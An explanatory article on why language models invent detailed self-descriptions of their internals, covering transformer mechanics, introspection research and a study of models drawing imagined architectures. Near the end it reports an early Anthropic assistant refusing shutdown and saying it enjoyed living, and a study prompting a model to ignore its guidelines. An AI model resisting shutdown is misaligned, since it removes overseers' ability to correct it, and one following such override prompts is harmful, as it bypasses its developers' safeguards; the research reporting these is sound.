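# Why language models invent precise descriptions of their own internals

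## What is inside a language model, and what makes a self-description confabulated

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, a word or a piece of a word at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When people ask a model about itself, it usually answers, often in considerable technical detail. Some of that detail is not based on any measurement, by the model or by anyone else. Researchers call an answer containing such detail a confabulation.

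Suppose a user asks a model why it kept going on a difficult puzzle, and the model replies, "Of my 64 layers, numbers 41 to 47 hold my motivation circuits. Right now about 62% of their activity is curiosity and 38% is the drive to be helpful, and the curiosity signal is what made me choose the longer solution." This answer is invented, but real ones in the same style are easy to find. *Another Blueprint In The Wall* (2026) draws on sixty sessions with six commercial models, and the most detailed sessions contain equations and exact dimensions. To judge the invented answer, a reader needs to know what a layer and a circuit are, and what the model was doing when it produced the number 62.

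### From a sentence to the next word

Today's best-known language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Given the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a transformer first splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and then looks up a list of numbers for each token. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This list is the start of the residual stream, the paper's term for a running list that each token carries through the whole model.

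The lists then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, has 96. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so what arrives at the end is the sum of the original list and everything the layers added. ("Read" is engineers' shorthand for multiplying by a table of numbers. Nothing in there is looking at anything.)

Part of each layer consists of attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The model needs them here, because the last token is only "is", and everything useful sits further back, at "Dallas" and "capital". What one head adds at token $i$ is

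$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at token $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and the two $W$ tables determine what the head copies and where it puts the copy. The $W$ tables are weights. Training fixed them, and they are the same for every text. The $x$ and $A$ values are activations, which the model computes afresh for this particular sentence. Much of the confusion about what a model could know of itself comes from running weights and activations together.

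The rest of the layer, the feed-forward part, works on each token separately with a large set of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own weights, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, so a model with 96 layers and a stream of 10,000 numbers would have nearly four million neurons.

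After the last layer, the program turns the stream at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. That completes one forward pass. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs another pass to get the next one.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the company Anthropic, correctly completes the Dallas sentence with "Austin", and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how it does so in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Most single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so the team trained a stand-in network with 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activation that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The case against using neurons has since weakened a little, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse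 in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as the learned units that researchers had substituted for them. A set of features that together carry out a computation is called a circuit. In the circuit that the Anthropic team found, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "Texas" and "capital" features together pushed the output towards "Austin". The model also used some shortcut reasoning in parallel.

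A circuit in a stand-in network is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence about how the model handled one short sentence, but it took specialized tools to get, and the team reports satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

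### A question about the model is one more text to continue

The model processes the question about the puzzle the same way it processes any other text. It splits the text into tokens, passes them through its layers, computes probabilities for the next token, and picks one. Unless someone has connected it to a measuring tool, it doesn't read a list of its layers or count its active neurons while doing this. After the words "Of my", a number is a likely continuation, so the model can write "64" without having measured anything, and generating a percentage takes no more computation than generating an adjective.

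Models learn the style of these self-descriptions from training text full of people describing their own minds. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), a solo paper by the lead researcher of the Dallas study, Lindsey calls this a playbook for acting like an introspective agent, whether or not the model is one. In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova compares such self-descriptions to a fictional character's diary. However rich the diary is, no real introspection by the character lies behind it, and a reader cannot work out from it what went on in the author's head. The comparison fits the puzzle answer well, because real and complicated processes produced the text, but they need not be the ones it describes.

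A model's statement about its present state could depend on that state, because the model computes each next token through its activations. While the model writes its reply, an attention head can draw on what earlier layers computed when they processed the user's question. The model's weights are less accessible, since they act on the stream but no step copies their values into it for later layers to use. Experiments can test whether a given statement does depend on the activations. Lindsey planted a known concept in a model's activations, asked whether the model noticed anything, and found that its answers sometimes did depend on them.

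### Shoppers, stockings and plausible reasons

A confabulation is a fluent account that a person or machine gives as fact, without deriving it from the thing it describes and without intending to deceive. The confabulator either didn't check the facts or had no way to, but the account can still be correct.

The classic demonstrations of confabulation come from studies of people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When interviewers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

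Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in this situation judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, using theories their culture supplies, rather than remembering how they decided. On this account, people cite a stocking's weave rather than its position on a table because the weave seems a more plausible reason to like it.

The same article reports an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that tests this more strictly. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five things in it, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her, then stated how much each factor had swayed them. Other people, who never saw the file, estimated how such factors would sway them in general. The two sets of answers matched closely, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99 depending on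 the quality being judged. On the applicant's intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated strongly with the true effects (0.94), but so did the outsiders' guesses (0.98). On how much they liked her, the readers' accounts failed to match the true effects (−0.31).

Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer could say from a general description of the situation. This rule applies to machines almost unchanged.

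Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also acknowledged picking situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about which factors would matter proved no better than their subjects' reports. In a more recent objection from philosophy, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) rightly distinguishes knowledge of what caused a decision, which the stocking case tests, from introspection of the deciding itself. This distinction may defend human introspection against the sceptics, but it does less to defend the model's puzzle answer, which is a claim about causes. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have a great deal of private knowledge, including knowledge of their current sensations and the focus of their attention, but doubted that people have access to the process that leads from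 that knowledge to a judgment.

### Four criteria, and a true sentence that fails one

Introspection has no agreed definition even for humans, and some scholars think it is an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Lindsey proposes a working definition for language models, with four criteria: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation.

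A self-description is accurate if it is true of the model's internal state. It is grounded if it causally depends on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.

Lindsey's example of a self-description that is accurate but not grounded is a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model. The model says this because it learned to in training, much as people know their blood type because someone told them. A network of a quite different design, trained on the same text, would produce the same sentence, and it would be false. An ungrounded truth like this does no harm by itself, but a user who checks the easy facts in an answer and finds them correct may trust the percentages in the next line just as much. A description can also be grounded but inaccurate, like the reading on a kitchen scale that always shows 50 grams too much.

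Internality requires that a model describe its internal state without inferring it from its own earlier output. Suppose a user has tricked a model past its safety training, and the model later says so. If it inferred this from its odd replies earlier in the conversation, the report fails the criterion, because anyone with the transcript could have made the same inference.

Metacognitive representation is the hardest of the four requirements to establish. If experimenters stimulate a model so that it tends to output the word "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and add "love" because that word has become likely. The sentence is accurate and grounded, but the model had not represented its own state before producing the word. Lindsey requires some internal representation of the state as a state, and acknowledges that the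 experiments give only indirect evidence of one.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a similar demand and think nobody has yet met it. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could detect tampering reliably without monitoring anything in their sense. Their point is fair, but it concerns how much to infer from a successful self-report, and the puzzle answer has problems well before that question arises.

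### Privileged access

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger to illustrate privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders do not have. You know whether you are hungry without looking in a mirror, while other people have to go by your face, your behaviour or what you tell them. For a language model to have privileged access to a quantity, the paper requires that the model can recover it because its internal states encode it, and that an observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably do so.

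The comparison with an observer matters because so much of a model's state follows from its input. A model that has been given a bleak short story may report that its internal state leans negative. The report could well be correct, and the model's activations could well have caused it, but anyone who had read the story would have guessed the same.

Researchers disagree about whether introspection requires privileged access. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition, on which an accurate self-description counts as introspection if a causal process links it to the internal state it describes. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature, and the sleeper wakes, reads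 the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The lightweight definition would count this as introspection, which it plainly isn't. Song and colleagues instead require the process to be more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because engineers who hold a model's weights can record every activation, whereas nobody can open a friend's head to check for hunger. A model's internal states are therefore private only relative to an observer with limited means.

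Aoki and colleagues tested their strict version with an experiment on control. They had four openly available models repeat one fixed sentence for fifty turns while trying to raise a score. The score came from a probe, a simple function trained to detect a property such as positive sentiment in the models' activations. The models were never told how the score was computed, and because the text stayed the same, an observer could not work out from it what the score measured. A few settings showed statistically significant effects, but these were small and were not consistent across models and datasets.

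*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the wider evidence mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. In another, models' stated judgments about grammar tracked their own internal probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

### Three claims in one answer

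The puzzle answer combines a fact about the model's design, a report of its current state, and an account of how it reached a solution, each of which needs different evidence.

The figure "64 layers" describes the model's design, so for an open model anyone can check it against the configuration file, the published record of the model's dimensions. A correct figure most likely came from training text or from the prompt, as "transformer" did, and it doesn't make the rest of the answer more credible. The claim that layers 41 to 47 hold "motivation circuits" would have to be tested by experiment, because configuration files don't list circuits.

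"62% curiosity" is a claim about the model's present state. Such a state might exist, and the model's later computation might depend on it, so all four of Lindsey's criteria apply. But the figure first needs a unit. Until someone specifies which activations count as curiosity and how to add them up, no measurement could confirm or contradict it.

The claim that curiosity "made me choose the longer solution" is an account of how the model computed its answer. The nearest parallel is the stockings example, in which a shopper can know which pair she prefers and still be wrong about why. A model could likewise report its state accurately but be wrong about what that state did. Checking the account would take an experiment like the one Lindsey and colleagues did on Texas. Researchers would have to find the model's curiosity features, if it has any, suppress them, and see whether it still writes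 the longer solution.

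## A claimed reading of one neuron, examined step by step

Another invented self-description is "Neuron 2,117 in layer 40 is 87 percent active." It sounds plausible because a model with 64 layers has a layer 40, the layer has thousands of neurons, and the program computes a number for each of them. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can print those numbers with a few lines of code.

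Without such help, the model would need to know the neuron's activation, which unit is numbered 2,117, what counts as 100 percent, and which token the claim is about. Each token gets its own forward pass, and the neuron gets a new activation in each one, so a fifteen-token sentence produces fifteen values, and the word "is" doesn't specify which one is meant.

### What reaches the next token

A layer with three neurons and a stream of two numbers is enough to show what happens to an activation. Suppose the stream at some token holds $x = (2, 1)$. Each neuron multiplies these two numbers by its input weights and adds the results. Its activation is that total, or zero if the total is negative. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of output weights and adds the result to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes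 the neurons of full-size models the same way.

| Neuron | Input weights | Activation | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −3) | 0 | (4, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 5 | (0, 2) |

Together the three neurons add 3 × (1, 0) + 0 × (4, 1) + 5 × (0, 2) = (3, 10). This sum alone doesn't show that neuron 1's activation was 3, because activations of 1, 0.5 and 4.75 would also have added up to (3, 10). The ambiguity is much worse in a real layer, which has a far larger surplus of neurons. The information isn't necessarily lost, because the stream still carries $x$, which determines all three activations. But some later layer would need weights that undo the addition, and training would have to have produced them.

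Even less information about neuron 1's weights remains after the computation. Its weights of (1, 1) turned the stream's (2, 1) into 3, but weights of (0, 3) or (1.5, 0) would have done the same.

Information from earlier tokens takes a second route. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes attention as the only operation that makes one token's numbers depend on another's. For every token at every layer, the program computes a key, which attention heads use for matching, and a value, which they copy from. It stores both to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers* that, at each layer, the computation for a new token can use earlier tokens' keys and values only from that same layer.

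Neuron 2,117 adds its contribution to the stream at the end of layer 40, after that layer's attention has finished, so by the rule it can first affect the keys and values of layer 41. A later token therefore receives it at layer 41 at the earliest, which leaves 24 of the 64 layers to turn it into words. The contribution can reach layer 1 only through the text, once the model has written something that depends on it.

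Language models can have some access to their own activations. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether a model can detect a change to its activations through its stored keys and values. The researchers added the pattern for a concept to layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model, but only while the program was storing keys and values for the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked the model about an injection. The model could detect it, and because the researchers had fixed the wording of the first exchange in advance, the evidence could only have come from the stored keys and values.

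A researcher's program can look up entry 2,117 of layer 40's activations by its address, but the forward pass has no such operation for activations. Attention heads select earlier tokens by how well a query matches the stored keys, and they retrieve a mixture of values. The other steps multiply and add in a fixed order. The only look-up by number comes at the start, when the program fetches each token's initial list from a table using the token's number, which is unrelated to any neuron.

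Singh and colleagues make the same distinction with an analogy from programming. An ordinary program computes with whatever its memory holds, while a "reflective" one can also describe what is stored there and use that description in its next steps. Every step of a transformer runs on activations, but this doesn't show whether the model ever has a description of them.

An experiment in the same paper comes fairly close to asking a model for a neuron reading. The researchers showed Llama models example sentences, each with one of two labels from a probe on the models' own activations, and had the models label new sentences. When the probe tracked whether the narrator had done something wrong, the models did well above chance. The researchers then trained the probe on shuffled labels, so that it measured an arbitrary direction in the activations, and accuracy fell almost to what a model would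 get by always giving the more common label. A neuron's input weights also define a direction in the activations. The models had worked examples and only had to choose between two labels, which is much easier than giving a figure like "87 percent".

### The number 2,117 is a place in a file

Even if the model could sense the activation, the neuron's number would remain a problem. If we swap neurons 1 and 3 of the earlier three-neuron layer in the model file, moving each one's input and output weights together, the activations become 5, 0 and 3. The layer then adds 5 × (0, 2) + 0 × (4, 1) + 3 × (1, 0), which is still (3, 10).

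This works for any layer of the form $W_2\, s(W_1 x)$, where $W_1$ has one row of input weights per neuron, $W_2$ has one column of output weights per neuron, and $s$ is a function that acts on each neuron's total separately. Let $P$ be a permutation, a table that only reorders rows. Replace $W_1$ with $P W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 P^\top$. Then

$$W_2 P^\top s(P W_1 x) = W_2 P^\top P\, s(W_1 x) = W_2\, s(W_1 x).$$

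The first step holds because $s$ acts on every neuron in the same way, so reordering the neurons before or after applying $s$ gives the same result. The second holds because $P^\top$ undoes $P$. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives the version with bias terms (constants added to each neuron's total) and a matching one for attention heads, so the same argument applies to "head 12" as to "neuron 2,117".

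The swap doesn't change the layer's output for any $x$, so it doesn't change anything computed from that output, including the probabilities and the sentence "Neuron 2,117 in layer 40 is 87 percent active". If that sentence was true before the swap, it will almost certainly be false afterwards, because a different neuron is now number 2,117. Since nothing the model writes can change with the numbering, its claim about the number can't be grounded.

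*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) distinguishes policy introspection, which requires a model to compute something about its own output probabilities, from mechanistic introspection, which requires it to compute something about its parameters (its weights). Reordering a model's neurons changes its parameters but not its output probabilities. A neuron's number is therefore a fact about the parameters that policy introspection could not recover.

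There are a great many such orderings. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 12,288 neurons in each layer, and the number of ways to arrange them is nearly 45,000 digits long. Every one of those arrangements gives the same model. (Rounding is a small loose end. Computers add with limited precision, so adding in a different order can alter the last digits and once in a while a token. Those accidents don't tell the model which neuron is which.)

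Engineers reorder neurons for practical reasons. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a survey of ways to store models with less precise numbers, covers methods that put channels with similar ranges next to each other so that each group can share one set of rounding settings. In the survey's words, a permutation "only relabels coordinates". *SMART-AIMC* (2026), a design for running models on analog chips, reorders the neurons within each layer and applies the inverse order to the weights that follow. If a company served one model on two kinds of hardware, neuron 2,117 could be a different neuron on each.

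The argument doesn't apply to some reports. A report that "something connected with Colorado is active" could depend on a particular neuron, whatever its number. Training could also link that neuron's activity to the words "neuron 2,117", as it could to any other name, and the report would then be correct until somebody reordered the neurons in the file. Layer numbers are less arbitrary because layers run in sequence, and swapping two would normally change the output. "Layer 40" therefore refers to a specific layer, once it's clear whether counting starts from 0 or 1.

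### A percentage needs a reference

Many current models use a gated version of the feed-forward layer, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. One set, $g$, feeds a curved function $s$ and produces the gate. The other, $u$, produces a plain total, the linear branch. The activation is their product, and the neuron adds it to the stream times its output weights $d$:

$$a = s(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{contribution} = a\,d.$$

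Suppose the gate is 0.5 and the linear branch is 6, so the activation is 3. With output weights of (2, 0), the neuron contributes (6, 0). Multiplying the weights in $u$ by ten and dividing those in $d$ by ten raises the linear branch to 60 and the activation to 30, and reduces the output weights to (0.2, 0). The neuron still contributes (6, 0), so the tenfold increase in activation has no effect on what the model does.

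Li and Shen show that any nonzero factor works, including a negative one, and that each neuron can have a different factor. Multiplying by −1 turns an activation of 3 into −3, so the sign is also a convention.

*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that the trick fails on the gate, because the curved function doesn't scale in proportion to its input. The usual choice, SiLU, gives 0.73 for an input of 1 and 1.76 for an input of 2, while proportional scaling would give 1.46. So a report about the gate alone would at least have a fixed scale. But people who talk about a neuron's activation in these models usually mean the product, and "87 percent active" doesn't specify whether it refers to the gate or the product.

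Mistaking a convention for a fact about the model can do practical damage. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) examines gradients, which measure how much a model's error would change with each weight. Engineers use them to decide which parts of a model to remove. Kim rescaled some of the attention weights in ELECTRA, a small language classifier, in compensating pairs so that its predictions stayed the same. This changed four of the 22 heads selected for removal by the gradient ranking. One trimmed model scored 94.84 percent on a sentiment test and the other 50.92 percent, which is about chance. More precise measurement would not have helped, because the function that the model computes doesn't determine the gradient scores.

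Giving the activation as a percentage of the neuron's highest recorded activation partly solves this problem. If that maximum is 30, an activation of 3 is 10 percent of it, and after the tenfold rescaling, 30 out of 300 is still 10 percent. But the maximum was recorded on a large collection of other texts, and the forward pass for the current conversation doesn't contain it.

The percentage can also be calculated in more than one way. If 97 of every 100 tokens in the collection gave the neuron an activation lower than 3, then an activation of 3 is at 10 percent of the maximum but at the 97th percentile. Cammarata notes in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that percentiles are more common today, probably because they are easier to think about.

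If the invented "87 percent active" is read as a percentile, the neuron would probably have been contributing very little, which is not what a reader would take the phrase to mean. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to that essay, reports that neurons in one Qwen model exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

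### Attention weights are real percentages

Attention weights are one kind of percentage inside a transformer that avoids this problem. For each token, an attention head computes a score for every token up to that point, then applies a function called softmax, which makes the scores positive and makes them add up to 1. If a head gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.6, then 60 percent of its attention goes to "Dallas", without needing a separate reference. The rescaling that changed Kim's gradient scores doesn't change these weights, and reordering the heads changes only the name of the head.

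Still, the head doesn't pass these shares on to the rest of the model. *Vegas* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, explains that the head uses the shares as weights to combine the stored values, and outputs the result. Suppose the head gives 60 percent to "Dallas", where one entry of the stored value is 10, and 40 percent to "capital", where the same entry is 0. That entry of the output is 6. It would also be 6 if the head gave 30 percent to a value of 20 and 70 percent to a value of 0.

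In principle, a head could pass on an attention share. If one entry of the values were 1 at "Dallas" and 0 everywhere else, the output would contain the 0.6. Later layers would then need a learned way to keep that number apart from the other heads' outputs and turn it into the words "60 percent". This would take a special arrangement of weights. When a model reports attention percentages, the fact that such percentages exist is no evidence that it used them.

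### When the text was written

The model couldn't have learned the reading from most of its training text. That text was written before training began, and nobody could measure the neuron with its final weights until training ended.

Even later documents don't help much with a claim about a neuron's current activation, because that depends on the conversation as well as the weights. A laboratory might publish a careful study of neuron 2,117 next year, but it would list activations on the laboratory's test sentences, not on what a user is typing now.

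The timing argument is weaker for facts about design. Before training a model, a company decides how many layers it will have, so a planning document, configuration file or system prompt can state the number correctly. The argument also has a gap because companies train models in stages. They could measure a model after the first stage and include the results in the text for the second. Those results might stay roughly true, because Shone and Dunlap found that later training reuses the functions neurons acquired in the first stage. Including them would take deliberate effort, and the model would be repeating a finding about an earlier version of itself.

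A model is more likely to confuse another model's neurons with its own. Published research now describes many real neurons by number, and future models will train on it. A model could correctly recall what neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of one of Meta's Llama models does, and then write the same thing about itself.

A model can still get a reading in other ways after training. A user can paste one into the prompt. A developer can connect the model to a tool that records activations and returns them as text, which the model can quote as it would a temperature from a weather service. The figure will be for tokens already processed, and the neuron will have new values by the time the model writes it down. Researchers can also train a model to report on its internals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe features in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, but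 they supplied each feature's pattern as an input and took the correct answers from outside tools.

So a model can state a true neuron reading, and can do so easily with a tool attached. Each of these routes starts from a measurement that somebody made, and a user can ask to see it. In an ordinary chat, with no tool and nothing relevant in the prompt, no such measurement supports the claim about neuron 2,117.

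### What researchers can establish about one neuron

Work from late 2026 has made it harder to dismiss the claim on the grounds that single neurons are too jumbled to mean much, as many researchers had thought for several years. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, but it is far higher than the 1.7 percent of neurons that a 2023 OpenAI project could interpret by its most generous measure.

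Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result by asking what a neuron adds to the stream instead of what activates it. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Their example, the Llama neuron above (number 2,760 in layer 28), activates for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and pushes the output towards "John" both times. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

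Short descriptions can also predict when a neuron will activate. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write such descriptions, and a judge model given only the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

Researchers still disagree about how tidy this makes a whole model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for its predictions to stay almost as good. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. If so many neurons matter for each token, even a clear reading of one neuron explains little about why a model wrote what it did.

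These groups learned what neurons do by recording activations over large collections of text, or by switching neurons off and watching what changed, rather than by asking the model that contains them. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, took this experimental approach with six models on 46 tasks. They found the 0.1 percent of neurons that mattered most for each task and replaced their activations with ones from a different version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average for other tasks of the same kind, such as another type of formal reasoning, and by 2.5 points for tasks of a different kind. These results show that a claim about neurons can be true, important and testable.

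The model that contains those neurons may be unable to describe what they do. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a model can report only a limited set of its internal representations, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. A neuron could have a clear function and a large effect and still be part of the automatic processing that the model can't report.

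The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website about single neurons, has some odd examples of a neuron changing what a model says about itself without the model mentioning the neuron. It tested all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B one at a time, first strengthening each neuron's contribution to the stream and then reversing it, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, according to another model that sorted the replies. No human has checked its labels. When neuron 271 in layer 7 was strengthened, the model answered, "I am a smallpox virus."

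## Sixty sessions in which models drew architectures in the style of engineering documents

In *Another Blueprint In The Wall* (September 2026), Afshin Khadangi of the University of Luxembourg reports that six commercial models produced designs for entire machines, some with pages of equations, layer counts and wiring diagrams. The models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, Grok 4.6 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind. Khadangi ran ten separate sessions with each model and made the same three requests in each one.

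The opening request described an audience of children and experts, had a child ask what architecture the model would like to have, and urged the model to be open for the children's sake. It also asked about the limits of the model's current design. The next request made the child a mathematics champion who wanted details, and the last asked for the complete design as a diagram drawn in text characters. Each request asked for more detail than the one before, but Khadangi never gave the models a configuration file, a measurement or any other new evidence about how they are built.

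### The same outline, with very exact numbers

Most of the answers described a similar machine. It keeps a block of working numbers and refines it over many rounds before writing anything. It spends more rounds on harder problems, stores notes in some kind of memory, sends different jobs to specialized parts, checks its results and has a rule for stopping.

Usually one or two sessions in each set of ten went into much more detail, and the exact figures come from these. GPT-6 Astra's most detailed design has 128 working slots, each holding 1,024 numbers, and four blocks that update them for at most 32 rounds. Grok 4.6's design, which it called HMR Net, has 48 blocks and 64 specialist networks, four of which work on any one token and pass each other messages over an "expert bus". GPT-5.6 Sol's design includes an alarm that detects loops. It goes off if the machine has made no progress and its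 state is more than 0.999 similar to its state five steps earlier.

Engineers had already published most of the components in these designs. Astra's repeated rounds resemble Universal Transformers (2019), which reuse the same layers many times, and its stopping rule resembles Adaptive Computation Time, in which a network learns how many steps to take. Grok's design mixes attention with state-space layers, which carry a fixed-size running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. Mamba made such layers well known, and Jamba combined them with attention and specialist networks. Both Claude models proposed reading raw bytes instead of tokens and grouping the bytes by how predictable they are, much as the Byte Latent Transformer does.

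The invented numbers are also consistent with each other. Claude Opus 5 described a design with a width of 8,192 and six reused layers containing about 4.1 billion weights in total. With the attention heads and feed-forward size it specified, each layer needs about 10.25 × 8,192² weights, or 0.69 billion, so six layers do need about 4.1 billion. But a model that has learned how engineers do this calculation can also do it for an invented design.

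### A wish is not yet a confabulation

Khadangi mainly asked the models what design they would prefer. A preference for 128 working slots can't be false in the way that a description such as "87 percent active" can, and most of the models distinguished preferences from descriptions fairly carefully.

| Model | From its most detailed design | How it described the design's status |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 128 working slots, up to 32 rounds | A proposal; it cannot inspect its complete implementation |
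| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proof search, several internal clocks | Hypothetical; it has no access to OpenAI's layer specifications |
| Claude Opus 5 | Raw-byte input, six reused layers | A proposal; it cannot inspect its own blueprint |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | State-space layers with occasional full attention | A wishlist |
| Grok 4.6 | 48 blocks, 64 specialist networks | A proposal, separate from Grok 4.6's unpublished internals |
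| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Long state-space derivation | A "dream" design, with some later wording that blurs this |

Astra's answer even included a warning that naming a learned slot doesn't give it a readable meaning, and that it would take separate evidence to show that slot 12 holds a particular mathematical step.

Gemini was the weakest case. It introduced its architecture as something it would like to have, but some of the later text could be read as a description of the current model. The request made this easy because it asked about present limits and future wishes together. A proposal becomes a confabulation when the text stops labeling it as a proposal and the reader takes it for a description.

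The study supports the fairly modest conclusion that this series of requests reliably produces detailed designs that resemble one another. Khadangi judged by reading whether each motif was clearly or partly present, and gives no rates for the motifs. The firmest count is for byte-level input, which appeared in all ten sessions with each Claude model. The designs reportedly varied much more in further sessions without the children, but the paper gives neither the number of these sessions nor the size of the difference. This comparison also can't show which part of the framing mattered, because the child, the appeal for openness and the warning about harm all came in one request.

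The study also has no ground truth. All six models are closed, so nobody outside the companies could compare a drawing with the model's actual architecture.

### Technical papers, psychology and a walk by the river

Khadangi attributes the shared outline to published research that the models trained on. This is an inference from resemblance, since outsiders can't search the training text, but it is a good one because nearly every component has a public precursor.

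Some of the vocabulary comes from psychology. The blueprints use "working memory" and "episodic memory", terms psychologists applied to people before engineers borrowed them for machines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such borrowing as common in writing about AI, from "artificial brain" to program parts that engineers label "vision" or "reasoning". A model trained on this writing can produce a sentence that sounds like a brain-scan report even though no scan took place. The evidence for this influence is thin, though, because it rests only on shared words.

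Researchers can inspect the training text of open models. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) followed two small model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, through their training and counted phrases about being an AI to find where they came from. "As an AI language model" never occurs in Pythia's main training text. It occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in the text used as a proxy for OLMo 2's main training text, and over 2,000 times per billion in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers later used to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant.

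The finished OLMo assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies. When Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25, with birdsong, a walk by a river or a jog in the park. These models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and a much larger assistant with more training might answer more consistently. Still, the results make it less surprising that Khadangi's models drew differently when imaginary children were present.

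Šekrst argues that a denial produced by training is no better evidence than an affirmation produced the same way. This may also apply to the caveats in Khadangi's sessions. The caveat "I cannot inspect my implementation" is correct but probably ungrounded, like a model's statement that it is a transformer.

### Tracing an answer back to fiction

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, tried to find which training passages lay behind particular answers from an early Anthropic assistant. In one of them the assistant refused to be shut down and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. For each passage $z$ in the training text, an influence function estimates how much adding $z$ to the training would have raised the probability of that answer:

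$$\text{influence}(z) \approx \nabla \log p(\text{answer})^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \log p(z)$$

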